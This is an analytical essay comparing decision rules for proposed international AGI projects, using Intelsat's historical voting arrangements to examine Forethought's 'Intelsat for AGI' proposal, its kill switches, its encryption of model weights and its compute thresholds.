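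If all of this failed, a single state could attack a computing site. The sites would be far from cities, and the designer says that a strike should follow only after milder pressure had failed, and never automatically. But only a few countries have the military strength to make such a threat, so they would hold the final check on the organisation, not the smaller countries that the 30% rule protects. The designer also wants states to keep their thresholds for intervention ambiguous, as nuclear powers do. This may encourage caution, but a government would find it hard to know which decisions could provoke an attack. The designer is unsure whether the approach as a whole would do more good than harm.

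The strategy exists in several versions, all with the same 30% example. One version's opening summary lists the halting powers of the organisation and the states together. The others separate them. The organisation restricts access to its computers and models, while the states hold the off-switches and may intervene. An organisation that controlled its own off-switch could refuse to use it. Separating the powers is clearer and closer to the detailed text in every version.

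### A third partner

Another proposal would include the European Union. The Future of Life Institute's *A Global AGI Agency* (2024) describes a $15,000 grant to Justin Bullock of the University of Washington to develop the idea. A coalition of the United States, the EU and China would lead a partnership with the big technology companies' laboratories. The United Nations and the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, would jointly house the partnership. Governments would subsidise projects and evaluate models, which seems to be an advisory role.

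*Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (Bullock, 2025) examines a world that has already created a single AGI, with a global agency as its main controller. Bullock prefers an "Open Agency" system, organised so that people can see how it works, to an AGI that acts as one unified agent. Bullock calls the scenario idealised, and it largely leaves out who approves the training run that creates the AGI.

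Neither the grant summary nor the report's executive summary contains a decision rule. The executive summary promises mechanisms for democratic accountability but mentions no votes, thresholds or vetoes. It lists centralised power and fair representation among ten challenges for the agency.

A third partner would prevent ties. If the United States, China and the EU had one vote each, any two could decide, and the EU would often cast the deciding vote. The superpowers might refuse this arrangement because the EU could side with either one to outvote the other on a training run. If the UN had a real say and the Security Council had to approve decisions, the United States and China could each veto them. Forethought thinks a US-led coalition would be less vulnerable to such a stalemate, but also less likely to include China. Its own design, Intelsat for AGI, gives the founders kill switches,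 but *My favourite version of an international AGI project* places China among the non-founders it would encourage to join.

### When equal partners disagree

Two partners with equal votes can't outvote each other, so whenever they disagree, the outcome depends on the default. Suppose each government would independently judge 80% of proposed training runs acceptable. If a run needs both to agree, 64% of runs go ahead. If a run continues unless both agree to stop it, 96% do. Because the governments would see the same test results, they would agree more often than this, which would narrow the gap, but the default would still matter a great deal.

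| Design | Who shares control | What happens in a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Joint US-China laboratory | Two governments and two chief executives | No default given |
| Multi-Sovereign strategy | All member states and the organisation's executive | Work stops if a large enough minority wants it to; no rule for restarting |
| Global AGI Agency | The US, the EU, China and companies | No default in the published summaries |
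| Coal and Steel Community | Six states and the High Authority | A tied proposal passes on a second reading if two large producers support it |

The Coal and Steel Community's rule comes from Article 28 of its founding treaty. When a proposal needed the Council's assent, a majority of the ministers had to support it, including at least one from a country that produced a fifth or more of the Community's coal and steel, which in practice meant France or West Germany. If the ministers split three to three and the High Authority insisted on the proposal, it passed if both France and West Germany had voted for it.

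This voting rule is clever for six countries, but it wouldn't reassure two superpowers, because its tie-break works only when the two big countries already agree. If the United States and China took the places of France and West Germany, China could pass a proposal against American opposition with the help of three smaller members.

Stopping seems the safer default for a dangerous training run, but a long stop would defeat the joint laboratory's purpose. Companies in both countries could carry on, the laboratory would fall behind, and the motive to race would return. Either government could cause this deliberately if it thought its own companies were ahead. A halt under the Multi-Sovereign strategy would at least apply to everyone who obeyed the rules, because the organisation would supervise all research above the threshold.

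The budget also needs a default for when members can't agree. International bodies sometimes reuse the previous year's budget, but CFG estimates that frontier costs multiply by 3.5 each year, so the previous year's budget would cover less than a third of what the laboratory needed to keep up.

One possible compromise would let either partner stop a run for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days. A technical panel that both had appointed in advance would then decide whether the stated danger was real. This would limit the use of a halt as a delaying tactic. The panel would need an odd number of members, and the governments would probably disagree strongly over who should fill the last seat.

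### Theft and secret projects

The partners would also have good reasons to distrust each other. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports that OpenAI and Microsoft accused DeepSeek of stealing parts of ChatGPT, and that OpenAI repeated the charge to a congressional committee in February 2026 (FDD, 2026). That month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Under the joint plan, OpenAI might have to merge with DeepSeek.

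Goldstein and Salib reply that such leaks are "a feature" between rivals who need to advance together. If both countries are supposed to have the same model, a researcher who carries an idea from one side to the other does no harm. This is a fair answer to concerns about theft between the partners, as long as both have roughly equal amounts to contribute. It doesn't address theft by anyone else, and a laboratory with staff from two rival countries would be difficult to guard.

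Secret projects are the more serious problem. A government could send some of its researchers to the joint laboratory, learn everything the laboratory discovers and add a few secret improvements at home. Its private model would always be slightly better than the shared one. Its rival would have put its best people and most of its money into the laboratory, so the cheater would be more likely to win than in an open race. A truce is attractive to two honest equals under the formula, but the same formula implies that each would be tempted to sign it and cheat.

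Goldstein and Salib acknowledge the danger of secret projects but argue that the most powerful systems will need large industrial sites, which are hard to hide. They point to the New START treaty, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, but concede that inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. They also argue that the two countries need transparency only about their very best models. Both countries would have less need to watch everyone else if they were confident that the joint laboratory was ahead, but they would first have to find out what everyone else had.

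The Multi-Sovereign strategy is more pessimistic about inspections, citing the Soviet Union, which signed the treaty banning biological weapons while about 40,000 people worked in its secret weapons network. Algorithms also improve, so a hidden project needs fewer chips each year for the same result. The strategy proposes tracking chips from the factory and gathering most of them at monitored sites, which would make cheating much harder but require far more trust at the start.

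The two governments have little experience working together on AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a 2025 paper, found that they cooperate much less than their companies and universities do. American firms have set up joint ventures in China, but Chinese rules keep the foreign share below half in some industries, such as aviation. Ventures under these rules avoid deadlock because the Chinese side can outvote the American side, an arrangement Washington couldn't accept in an AGI project.

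A science agreement that the two countries renewed in December 2024 is a more encouraging precedent. According to Simon and Wagner (2025), it requires reciprocity in research and closer oversight of data security, both of which a joint laboratory would need. The governments' first talks on AI, in 2024, went less well. The American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, reports that the two countries have since announced that they will resume the dialogue. They would probably have to settle their dispute over chip exports before they could discuss a laboratory in which they share chips equally.

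## How Intelsat shared votes among countries

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, is the model for Forethought's Intelsat for AGI. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. At first, the United States could outvote all the other members combined, whereas a joint US-China laboratory would have two members of roughly equal strength. Intelsat's temporary rules favoured the United States, and its later permanent rules favoured it much less.

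### The company that cast America's votes

Each member government could name a company or public body to pay its share and vote on its behalf. The United States named Comsat, the Communications Satellite Corporation, which Congress had authorised in 1962. According to Snow's *Competition by Private Carriers in International Commercial Satellite Traffic*, communications carriers such as AT&T bought half of Comsat's stock and the public bought the rest. Comsat was private, but GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, lists three federal agencies that were responsible for instructing it.

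Comsat, which had the largest vote, also managed the satellite system. It recommended which satellites to buy and then voted on its own recommendations. An AGI project would have the same arrangement if one American company both trained the models and cast the American vote.

Under the temporary rules in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), Comsat, the manager, needed the governing committee's approval for any contract above $500,000. Contracts that Comsat had signed before the agreement opened for signature were exempt. These included the contract for the first satellite, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Hadshar. An American company could join an AGI project on similar terms, bringing a half-finished model that no other member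 had voted to train.

### Sixty-one votes and a few more

On the Interim Communications Satellite Committee, a member's votes equalled its percentage share of the costs. The first shares were based on estimates of international telephone traffic that also counted long domestic calls, which helped the United States because of its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States had 61 votes, the United Kingdom 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. The European members had 30.5 in total, and Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 between them.

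Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block them alone, as long as members with another 8.5 votes attended to make a quorum. Fourteen important matters needed the largest member's votes plus 12.5 more. They included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches and Comsat's fee.

The European members could veto a proposal only if they stayed almost completely united. Suppose Comsat recommended a new type of satellite, which needed 73.5 votes to pass, including 12.5 from the allies of the United States. If the United Kingdom, France and West Germany objected with their 20.6 votes, the other allies had 18.4, so the United States could still get the 12.5 it needed. If every European member objected, only 8.5 allied votes were left and the proposal failed. But if Italy and Switzerland then changed sides, their 4.2 votes would be enough to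 pass it.

For the first satellites, even that veto was temporary. If the committee hadn't decided within 60 days, the extra votes needed fell from 12.5 to 8.5, the number Canada, Japan and Australia had together. MacAskill and Hadshar report that the United States had insisted on including those three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

The agreement also protected the American majority from new members. Countries that joined later could together receive at most 17% of the votes, with existing members' shares shrinking in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6%. MacAskill and Hadshar give the initial share as 60.1%, which would put the minimum at about 49.9%, just short of a majority, but the treaty's annex gives 61.0%.

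Europe had no such protection. If latecomers had taken their full 17%, the United States could have got the extra 12.5 votes it needed from them alone, and a united Europe could no longer have blocked any decision. The committee made most of its decisions unanimously, so these thresholds mattered mainly for their influence on bargaining.

### How the United States gave up its majority

The founders had agreed to negotiate permanent rules later, largely as a concession to the Europeans, who expected to be in a stronger position once American technology was less dominant. The talks began in 1969 with 69 members and took 27 months, according to Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation for most of that time (COMSAT History Project, *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, 1985).

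The temporary rules would stay in force until permanent ones replaced them, which favoured the United States. The new agreement also needed the support of members with at least two thirds of the existing shares, so the United States could have refused it and kept its majority. Washburn thought Comsat's managers accepted the change because membership was growing so quickly that they saw an international organisation as inevitable.

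Intelsat is good evidence against Belfield's prediction that Washington would offer its allies consultation but no votes. In 1964 Washington gave them votes that it sometimes needed, and in 1971 it agreed to give up its majority. But it gave up control of a telephone and television network, which is much easier to part with than control of AGI.

### A board with two ways to pass a decision

The permanent rules took effect in February 1973. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) describes a Board of Governors with about 20 members, plus up to five more for groups of small users. Each governor represented one large investor or a group of smaller ones.

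Every March, Intelsat recalculated each member's investment share from what that member had recently paid to use the satellites. A country that made more calls through the system had to invest more, which gave it more votes.

No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. The rules divided any excess equally among the other governors, which helped the smallest most in proportion to their existing votes. If the United States was due 52% of the votes on a board of 20, the other 19 governors would each gain 0.63 percentage points. A governor with 1% would then have 1.63%, and one with 10% would have 10.63%.

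A substantive decision could pass with the approval of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. With the maximum 40% of the votes, the United States could stop the others from reaching two thirds, but 17 of the 20 governors could still outvote it. It therefore needed three other governors on its side to block a decision.

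To buy the new type of satellite, the United States needed the support of at least three other governors with 26.7% of the votes between them. If the United States opposed the purchase and only two governors sided with it, the other 17 could still buy the satellite. They could not have done so under the temporary rules.

The American position kept weakening as other countries used the system more. By the mid-1980s Comsat's share was 23%, according to the Cato Institute's *great satellite shootout*. The table assumes a board of 20 governors and gives Comsat votes equal to that share. It shows the weighted route for passing a decision, since Comsat would otherwise have had to persuade 16 other governors.

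| Rules | US votes | Support the US needed to pass a decision | Support the US needed to block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964, ordinary matters | 61% | None | None |
| 1964, important matters | 61% | Members with 12.5% | None |
| 1964, first satellites after 60 days | 61% | Members with 8.5% | None |
| 1973, at the cap | 40% | Three or more governors with 26.7% | Three governors |
| Mid-1980s | 23% | Three or more governors with 43.7% | Three or more governors with over 10.3% |

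### Equal votes and a slow handover

Two other bodies gave each member one vote. Governments sat in the Assembly of Parties, and the companies and agencies that paid for the system sat in the Meeting of Signatories. Substantive decisions in both needed the support of two thirds of those voting. The Assembly considered long-term policy and confirmed the Director General, and the Meeting set general rules on access and charges, but neither could take over the Board's work.

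The Assembly also voted on amendments, which then had to be ratified by either two thirds of the members, if they held two thirds of the investment, or 85% of the members, whatever they had invested. There were 79 members when negotiations ended, so any 68 could change the treaty even if the United States objected.

The Assembly had less power over rival satellite systems, the most controversial issue in the negotiations according to Snow. The United States wanted a single global system, while the Europeans wanted the option of their own. Under the compromise, a member planning a separate international system had to consult the Assembly about whether the system would do Intelsat significant economic harm. The U.S. State Department argued that anything less than two-thirds support in the Assembly counted as a finding against a regional system. But the findings were only recommendations, so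 a member could ignore them and remain in Intelsat. Unlike MAGIC, an AGI project with the same rule would have no monopoly.

After losing its majority, Comsat went on managing the satellites under a six-year contract until 1979. The Board could therefore outvote the United States but still relied on an American company to carry out its decisions. At first, Intelsat's new Secretary General could observe Comsat's major contract negotiations but had no authority to supervise the company. A Director General was due to take over supervision by the end of 1976.

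### The case for copying Intelsat

MacAskill and Hadshar define AGI slightly more strictly than usual, as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental tasks. They expect people to use it mainly for commerce. Intelsat seems a closer match in this respect than the Manhattan Project, which built a weapon, or CERN, which does scientific research, because it sold a commercial service that also had great strategic value. MacAskill and Hadshar don't claim that Intelsat is clearly superior to the other two models, or that a joint AGI project is a good idea.

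The best evidence for using Intelsat as a model is that it worked. The United States had the money and technology to build a system alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. Countries reached an international agreement only two years after the 1962 US law. Intelsat's satellites covered the world by 1969, and the rival Soviet system stayed small. The allies gained access to the technology and some influence over it.

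The United States also used Intelsat to change which satellite technology was adopted. AT&T had planned a system of medium-altitude satellites that would mostly have served rich countries. Intelsat instead chose a system whose satellites each stay above one point on the equator, which requires fewer satellites and cheaper ground stations. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that a joint AI project could similarly favour safe and beneficial applications.

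They concede four differences between satellites and AGI:

- The benefits of AGI could be far larger. They put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion. This might make agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth a lot.
- AGI has more important military uses, so the United States might refuse to share it. They suggest limiting membership to close allies, or giving later members less access.
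- Governments had much more experience with satellites and telephone networks than they have with AI.
- The United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. This gives them the kind of leverage that Belfield described, but could make negotiations slower.

The last difference weakens the argument from speed. The Europeans settled quickly in 1964 partly because they had no realistic way to build a rival system. They also accepted poor terms because they expected better ones later, which they got eight and a half years after the first agreement. Waiting that long for a fair say in a telephone network is inconvenient, but in an AGI project the most important training runs might be over before the wait ends.

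The American share of votes would not necessarily fall, either. Other countries caught up in their use of satellites, but a country that led in AGI might use it to extend its lead. If votes followed use, as they did in Intelsat, that country would gain votes as it pulled ahead. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects to become more dominant.

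### Halting for safety

The list of four differences omits stopping, which is probably the hardest difference for the analogy. The Intelsat agreements have no procedure for halting work that has become dangerous. The main accident they provide for is a broken satellite, and the only provision in the temporary rules is that members aren't liable to one another for the resulting losses.

Intelsat's closest equivalent to permission for a training run was launch approval. It was one of the fourteen important matters, so European members could block it by voting together, but for the first satellites the number of votes needed fell after 60 days. This made sense for launches because a long delay would have wasted money and hurt prestige, while a bad choice of satellite would have harmed few people. In an AGI project, the same rule would let a training run go ahead with less support once members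 had disagreed for 60 days about whether it was safe.

Stopping work already under way would be even harder. A halt wasn't on the 1964 list, so it would have been an ordinary matter. The United States could have ordered one alone, but all the other members together, with 39 votes, could not. Under the 1973 rules, a halt would have been a substantive decision, which the United States could no longer make alone but could have blocked with three friendly governors.

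The permanent agreement contains one power that an AGI project could adapt. The Assembly could require measures to stop Intelsat's activities from conflicting with a general international treaty that at least two thirds of Intelsat's members had joined. If enough members of an AGI project had joined a treaty on AI safety, an assembly with equal votes could use this power to order a halt, and the United States couldn't block it alone. But Intelsat's Assembly normally met every two years, and an extraordinary meeting needed a request from the Board or a third of the members, so a training run could easily finish before a similar assembly met.

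A deeper problem is that tying votes to use in an AGI project would give the most votes against a halt to the heaviest users, who would lose the most from one. A catastrophe could harm people in every country, including those with 1% of the votes or none. Tying votes to use is a fair way to set budgets and prices, because the members with the most votes pay most of the cost of a mistake.

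## Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat based votes on how much each country used its satellites, so the American share fell as other countries used them more. Will MacAskill of Forethought proposes basing votes in an AGI project on ownership instead, with the United States owning 52%. Under his proposal, which Forethought published in January 2026, allies would have a say in a short list of major decisions. They would also get two safeguards in case the United States stopped respecting the votes: kill switches in the data centres, and model weights that no country could unlock alone.

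MacAskill defines AGI as a system that can do essentially every economically useful task that people can do, and do it more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. After building AGI, the project would build superintelligence. He thinks most of the benefit comes from giving the project at least a short monopoly on AGI and ensuring that the leading country cannot slide into dictatorship. The monopoly matters because a developer without close rivals can pause for a few months at a critical time without losing its lead.

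He presents the design twice, first as a summary with reasons and then as a draft treaty in plain English. Some of the differences between the two versions would change who controls the project.

### Nine founders

The founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential for making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The Five Eyes countries already share secrets, and the other four have bargaining power over AI hardware.

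Taiwan has at least as much of that power, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Taiwan could still buy shares as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization, perhaps at a discount in return for chip factories. MacAskill assumes that the United States wouldn't accept China as a founder, but China could also join later.

| Owner | Share of equity | Votes |
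|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later members and other investors | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

Companies and private investors could buy shares and receive profits but could never vote, whereas shareholders hold the votes in a rival proposal for open global investment. Selling shares fits Forethought's description of the Intelsat model as treating AGI as commercial infrastructure.

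MacAskill doesn't divide the 15 points among the eight smaller founders. An equal split would give each about 1.9 points. A split by size of economy would give New Zealand roughly 0.2, which could leave it without a seat on the board of governors, since the board is open only to countries with more than 1% of the investment. New Zealand's agreement would still count for as much as Japan's whenever the founders had to agree.

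A country in good standing stays outside the project but agrees not to train frontier models. In return it gets cheap, restricted API access, trade in AI products, some free equity and a promise that the project won't use AI to violate its sovereignty. Half of the free equity would go to these countries in equal amounts and half in proportion to population. If every country shared the free equity, India would receive about 0.9% of the project's total equity, slightly too little for a board seat even if free shares counted as investment.

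Free shares probably would not carry votes. The summary ties votes to equity, but the draft treaty reserves "influence over the decisions" for members.

### What counts as a major decision

The United States would hold a majority of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founders.

In the summary, MacAskill gives three examples of major decisions: the fundamental parts of the model spec, releases of model weights, and deployment. The draft treaty has nine:

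- choosing the company that develops the AI
- setting constraints on the model spec, for example that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person
- deploying a model
- passing intellectual property to a private company
- releasing model weights
- excluding a country or company that is willing to invest and follow the rules
- deciding whether a non-member is in good standing
- amending the treaty
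- enforcing the project's agreements

The list usefully covers contractors, membership and amendments, which less detailed proposals often ignore, but neither version includes starting, enlarging or pausing a training run. MacAskill writes that major decisions "include" those he lists, so a court or a chairman who read the list broadly might add others. On a plain reading, though, training is an ordinary matter, so the United States could start a run against the wishes of every other member, and they couldn't pause it.

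The same rule would let the United States pause a run without asking anyone. It would work well if American leaders were the most cautious in the project, but it would make the project's safety depend on who was president.

Using a model inside the project might also fall outside the list. A laboratory could use a new model for its own AI research for months before offering it to anyone outside. In an intelligence explosion, that could be the most dangerous use, and a contractor could reasonably argue that it hadn't deployed the model.

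The rule on the model spec has a similar gap. Only the constraints on the spec count as major decisions. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that the most obvious arrangement would give a project's governing board ultimate authority over its AI, including when the spec is unclear. If interpreting an unclear passage is an ordinary decision, an AI that defers to the board would in those cases be deferring to the United States.

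### Counting the votes

MacAskill gives the percentages but does not work out which coalitions they allow. The table shows these coalitions under two assumptions added here: that every point of equity carries a vote, and that the eight smaller founders have equal shares.

| Supporters | Votes | Founders | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US alone | 52 | 1 | Passes | Fails |
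| Everyone except the US | 48 | 8 | Fails | Fails on votes |
| The Five Eyes | 59.5 | 5 | Passes | Fails on both counts |
| The US and seven other founders | 65.1 | 8 | Passes | Fails on votes |
| All nine founders | 67 | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| The US, five other founders and all non-founders | 94.4 | 6 | Passes | Passes |
| The US, four other founders and all non-founders | 92.5 | 5 | Passes | Fails on founders |

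Nothing passes without the United States. That includes any penalty against it, because enforcement is a major decision.

The founders have 67 votes combined, just above the two-thirds threshold of 66.7, so together they can pass any proposal even if all the non-founders, with 33 votes, oppose it. The margin is only a third of a vote, so any founder with more than that could defeat the proposal by siding with the non-founders.

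In practice the United States would rarely need all the founders. It needs 14.7 votes from others, some of which could come from non-founders. Persuading five of its eight fellow founders would usually be harder. Any four founders can block a major decision, so the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could stop a weight release that all the Five Eyes countries wanted.

One early critic overlooked this and called the proposal a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes, claiming that those five countries would have 67% of the votes. That share belongs to all nine founders. The critic was right that the Five Eyes could control ordinary decisions, and the United States could make those even without the other four countries' votes.

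### Shares that carry no votes

The table overstates the allies' voting power because many of the shares won't carry votes. Companies can't vote, so every share they buy reduces the voting total. Once 22 of the 100 points carry no vote, the United States has 52 of the remaining 78, exactly two thirds.

The United States would start above that level. The project would sell the 23 points in stages to pay for successive training runs, so at first nobody would hold them, and the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. If the free shares also carried no votes, it would have 52 of 67, or 78%. Either way, it could meet the two-thirds requirement alone from the first day, and only the founders' count would restrain it.

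Other countries could reduce the American share by buying in, but the timing of each sale isn't on the list of major decisions. Washington could delay sales or sell mainly to companies. It couldn't openly turn away a willing country without the founders' agreement, at least under the summary's rules.

All of this assumes that the threshold is two thirds of the votes that members can cast. Suppose instead that it's two thirds of all equity, the 23 points go to companies, and the free shares have no votes. Only 67 votes exist, and a major decision still needs 66.7, so any founder with more than a third of a point has a veto. A real treaty would have to supply the missing definition, because it determines whether the United States needs nobody else's votes or nearly everybody's.

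### What the draft treaty leaves out

The founders' count, which matters so much in the summary, doesn't appear in the draft treaty. Nor do several other protections.

| Subject | Summary | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Major decisions | Two thirds of votes and two thirds of founders | Two thirds of votes |
| Kill switches | Leaders of all the founders have access | Absent |
| Model weights | Encrypted and split among the founders | Absent, though nobody may be able to steal the models |
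| Board of governors | Countries with more than 1% of investment | Absent |
| Frontier training elsewhere | Members ban it | Members need approval above 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Safety framework | Absent | Adopted by two thirds of votes |
| Duration | Absent | Temporary |

Under the draft treaty, the United States could begin with enough votes to make every major decision alone. It could choose the contractor, release the weights and rewrite the treaty. It could also declare another country no longer in good standing, which would end that country's AI trade and the promise to respect its sovereignty.

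MacAskill surely didn't intend to remove the founders' count. He describes the draft as the same proposal in further detail, and says elsewhere in the note that the most important decisions should meaningfully constrain American power. He probably lost the count when he simplified the text. But negotiators in a hurry tend to start from whatever draft exists, and he wrote this one partly for a moment when political leaders might suddenly want a project. An American negotiator who found the count missing would have no reason to restore it.

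The draft adds two protections that the summary lacks, a safety framework and an end date. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought argues that people will design a better system after more thought and with help from advanced AI.

If necessary, an expert committee would decide when the project had reached AGI, and its decision would start the five-year period. The draft doesn't say who appoints the committee, so the United States could presumably choose its members. The draft also doesn't say what happens if the project's members miss the five-year deadline. If the temporary rules stayed in force, as Intelsat's did, the delay would suit the United States.

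### Who can pull a kill switch?

Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The project would have kill switches in case the United States creates AGI and then takes full control of the data centres. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to the switches, but it is unclear whether each leader could use one alone.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the note with fuller footnotes, includes a milder alternative that Lukas Finnveden suggested. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its share at any time. MacAskill says this would constrain the United States less than the original switches would, so those switches probably reach beyond a founder's own chips, but they might still need several leaders to act together.

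If one leader can use the switch alone, the voting rules matter much less than they seem to. New Zealand, with perhaps 0.2% of the equity, could stop a training run that everyone else supported. The allies would then have a power over training that they don't get from the list of major decisions. This would also create a risk of mistakes and blackmail. If each of nine leaders had an independent 2% chance of wrongly using the switch in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that year would be about 17%.

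Requiring all nine leaders to agree would make the switch useless, since the United States would never help shut down its own takeover. Requiring three would be better. Three allies could act without American consent, and if each leader had the same 2% chance of making a mistake in a given year, the risk of three independent mistakes in the same year would be below 0.1%. The real risk would be higher because the leaders might all believe the same false report.

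A switch also has to work when someone is trying to disable it. American soldiers who had seized a data centre could keep Tokyo and Berlin from using the switch by cutting the connection. The multiparty control that Belfield described for chips would be harder to defeat, because the machines run only after every party has signed. A project could also make permission expire every few days unless enough founders renewed it. Cutting the connection would then stop the machines when the permission ran out.

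MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept kill switches. Finnveden's version would be easier for the United States to accept, but it is much weaker. If the eight allies equally shared the half of the chips located outside the United States, any one of them could destroy about 6% of the total, which would be a minor setback. All eight together could destroy half, but the United States could still run an existing AGI on the other half.

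### Model weights in nine pieces

The other safeguard protects the model weights. The project would encrypt them, if technically feasible, and give each founder a part. Nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders, or six out of nine, agreed. Forethought suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard cryptographic method, or something similar.

For example, suppose the secret is the number 7. A straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, can encode it. Three countries each get one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two countries can combine their points to draw the line and find the 7. One country alone learns nothing useful, because lines through its point can cross the axis anywhere.

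To require six countries, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *s* is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Each founder gets one point on the curve. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so five points reveal nothing about *s*. The secret would normally be the key that decrypts the weights, since the weights are enormous.

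This enforces part of the voting rule mathematically. Four founders could refuse to release the weights, and no American majority could overrule them. But the encryption protects the weights only in storage. To train or run a model, the chips need the weights in usable form, so a government that seized a working data centre might get them without anyone's piece of the key. The safeguard therefore also depends on the kill switches. If the allies shut the machines down in time, the working copy would disappear from memory, leaving only the encrypted one, provided the contractor hadn't kept another usable copy.

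The method would also let six of the eight allies decrypt the weights without the United States, a consequence MacAskill doesn't discuss. They would have half of the project's computers on their territory, so they could leave with the model and run it themselves, even though nothing can formally pass without American votes.

A simple fix would be to split the key into two halves and require both. The United States would hold one half, and the allies would share the other so that any five of them could reconstruct it. Decryption would then need the United States and five allies, as a major decision does under the founders' count.

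### The 10²⁷ FLOP rule

To train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project, members would need the project's approval and would have to accept oversight to verify that the model couldn't meaningfully automate AI research. MacAskill singles out this ability because it could set off an intelligence explosion. Forethought's introduction to the series argues more broadly that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities and promote helpful ones, such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. It is uncertain whether developers can separate the two.

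The threshold was slightly above the largest training runs when MacAskill published it and is now about level with them. In September 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ operations before June 2027. Epoch AI put the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about half of that. By October 2026, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, was citing New York Times figures of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

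Epoch AI also finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, leading models would be at about five times the threshold a year from now, and almost every new frontier model would need permission. MacAskill wants the project itself to pay for even larger runs, three or ten times the size of those that would otherwise happen.

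A limit on training runs misses some of what makes AI more capable. Parekh argues that the usual picture of ever bigger training runs leaves out synthetic data and the interactions among billions of AI agents. A company could also stay under 10²⁷ FLOP in training and then use far more compute to run the finished model, for instance by having thousands of copies do AI research. The treaty's check on a model's ability to do AI research applies only to models above the threshold.

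The bigger weakness is that the United States could on its own approve an outside training run or change the threshold, since neither is a major decision. It could let an American company, or its own military, train a model larger than the project's. The oversight rule would still apply, but the United States could block any attempt to enforce it. The allies' kill switches would not help, because they are only in the project's data centres.

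So the monopoly would bind everyone except the country most able to break it. Counting the approval of outside runs and changes to the threshold as major decisions would close this loophole without slowing the project much.

### A safety framework without a safety authority

The draft treaty requires testing to minimise the risk that people lose control of AGI. It also requires that the models be unable to help anyone carry out a catastrophic plan, such as making a new biological weapon. Development must follow a safety framework that members adopt with two thirds of the votes.

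No separate body would judge whether a model met these requirements. The contractor would probably run the tests, because it would have the engineers and the machines. If members disagreed about a result, the board would treat the question as an ordinary decision, and the United States would settle it because it would have the most votes. A framework that set clear limits in advance could prevent some of these disagreements, but the contractor or the United States would still have to interpret borderline results.

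The negotiation over the framework might be the allies' best opportunity to gain shared control over training. They could refuse to adopt a framework unless it required the founders' agreement before each large increase in computing power, or let any four founders pause a training run. Either provision would establish shared control without changing the treaty. This would work only if the United States needed the allies' votes, and under the draft treaty it might not. It also depends on whether development can begin without a framework. If it can't, delay helps the cautious members, but if the contractor can start during the negotiation, delay helps the United States.

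Another note in the same series, Forethought's outline of a global convention, has a firmer rule for pausing. The United States would pause frontier development for one month when AI crossed set capability thresholds, and would invite other countries to draft treaties. MacAskill could have written a similar trigger into Intelsat for AGI. The pause would be short, but members would have agreed to it before anyone knew whose model would trigger it.

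### What the United States would get for 48% of the votes

The United States would join to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. MacAskill also thinks some of the best American researchers would rather work for an international project than a purely national one, and would more readily accept strict security there.

The United States would save a modest amount at first. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends. If only the founders paid for it, in proportion to their equity, the United States would pay about $776 billion and its eight partners $224 billion. If investors then bought all 23 points at the same price, the United States would pay $578 billion. Most of this larger saving would come from investors, who could buy shares in an American company instead.

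The allies could also pressure the United States by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China, to close their markets to American AI, or to stop their citizens from working on American projects. They could start an "Airbus for AGI", after the European aircraft maker that several countries created partly to avoid an American monopoly. MacAskill even includes cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. He concedes that many of these threats look far-fetched today, but expects governments to behave differently if they think they are about to lose all their power. He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, since the United States would give up so little.

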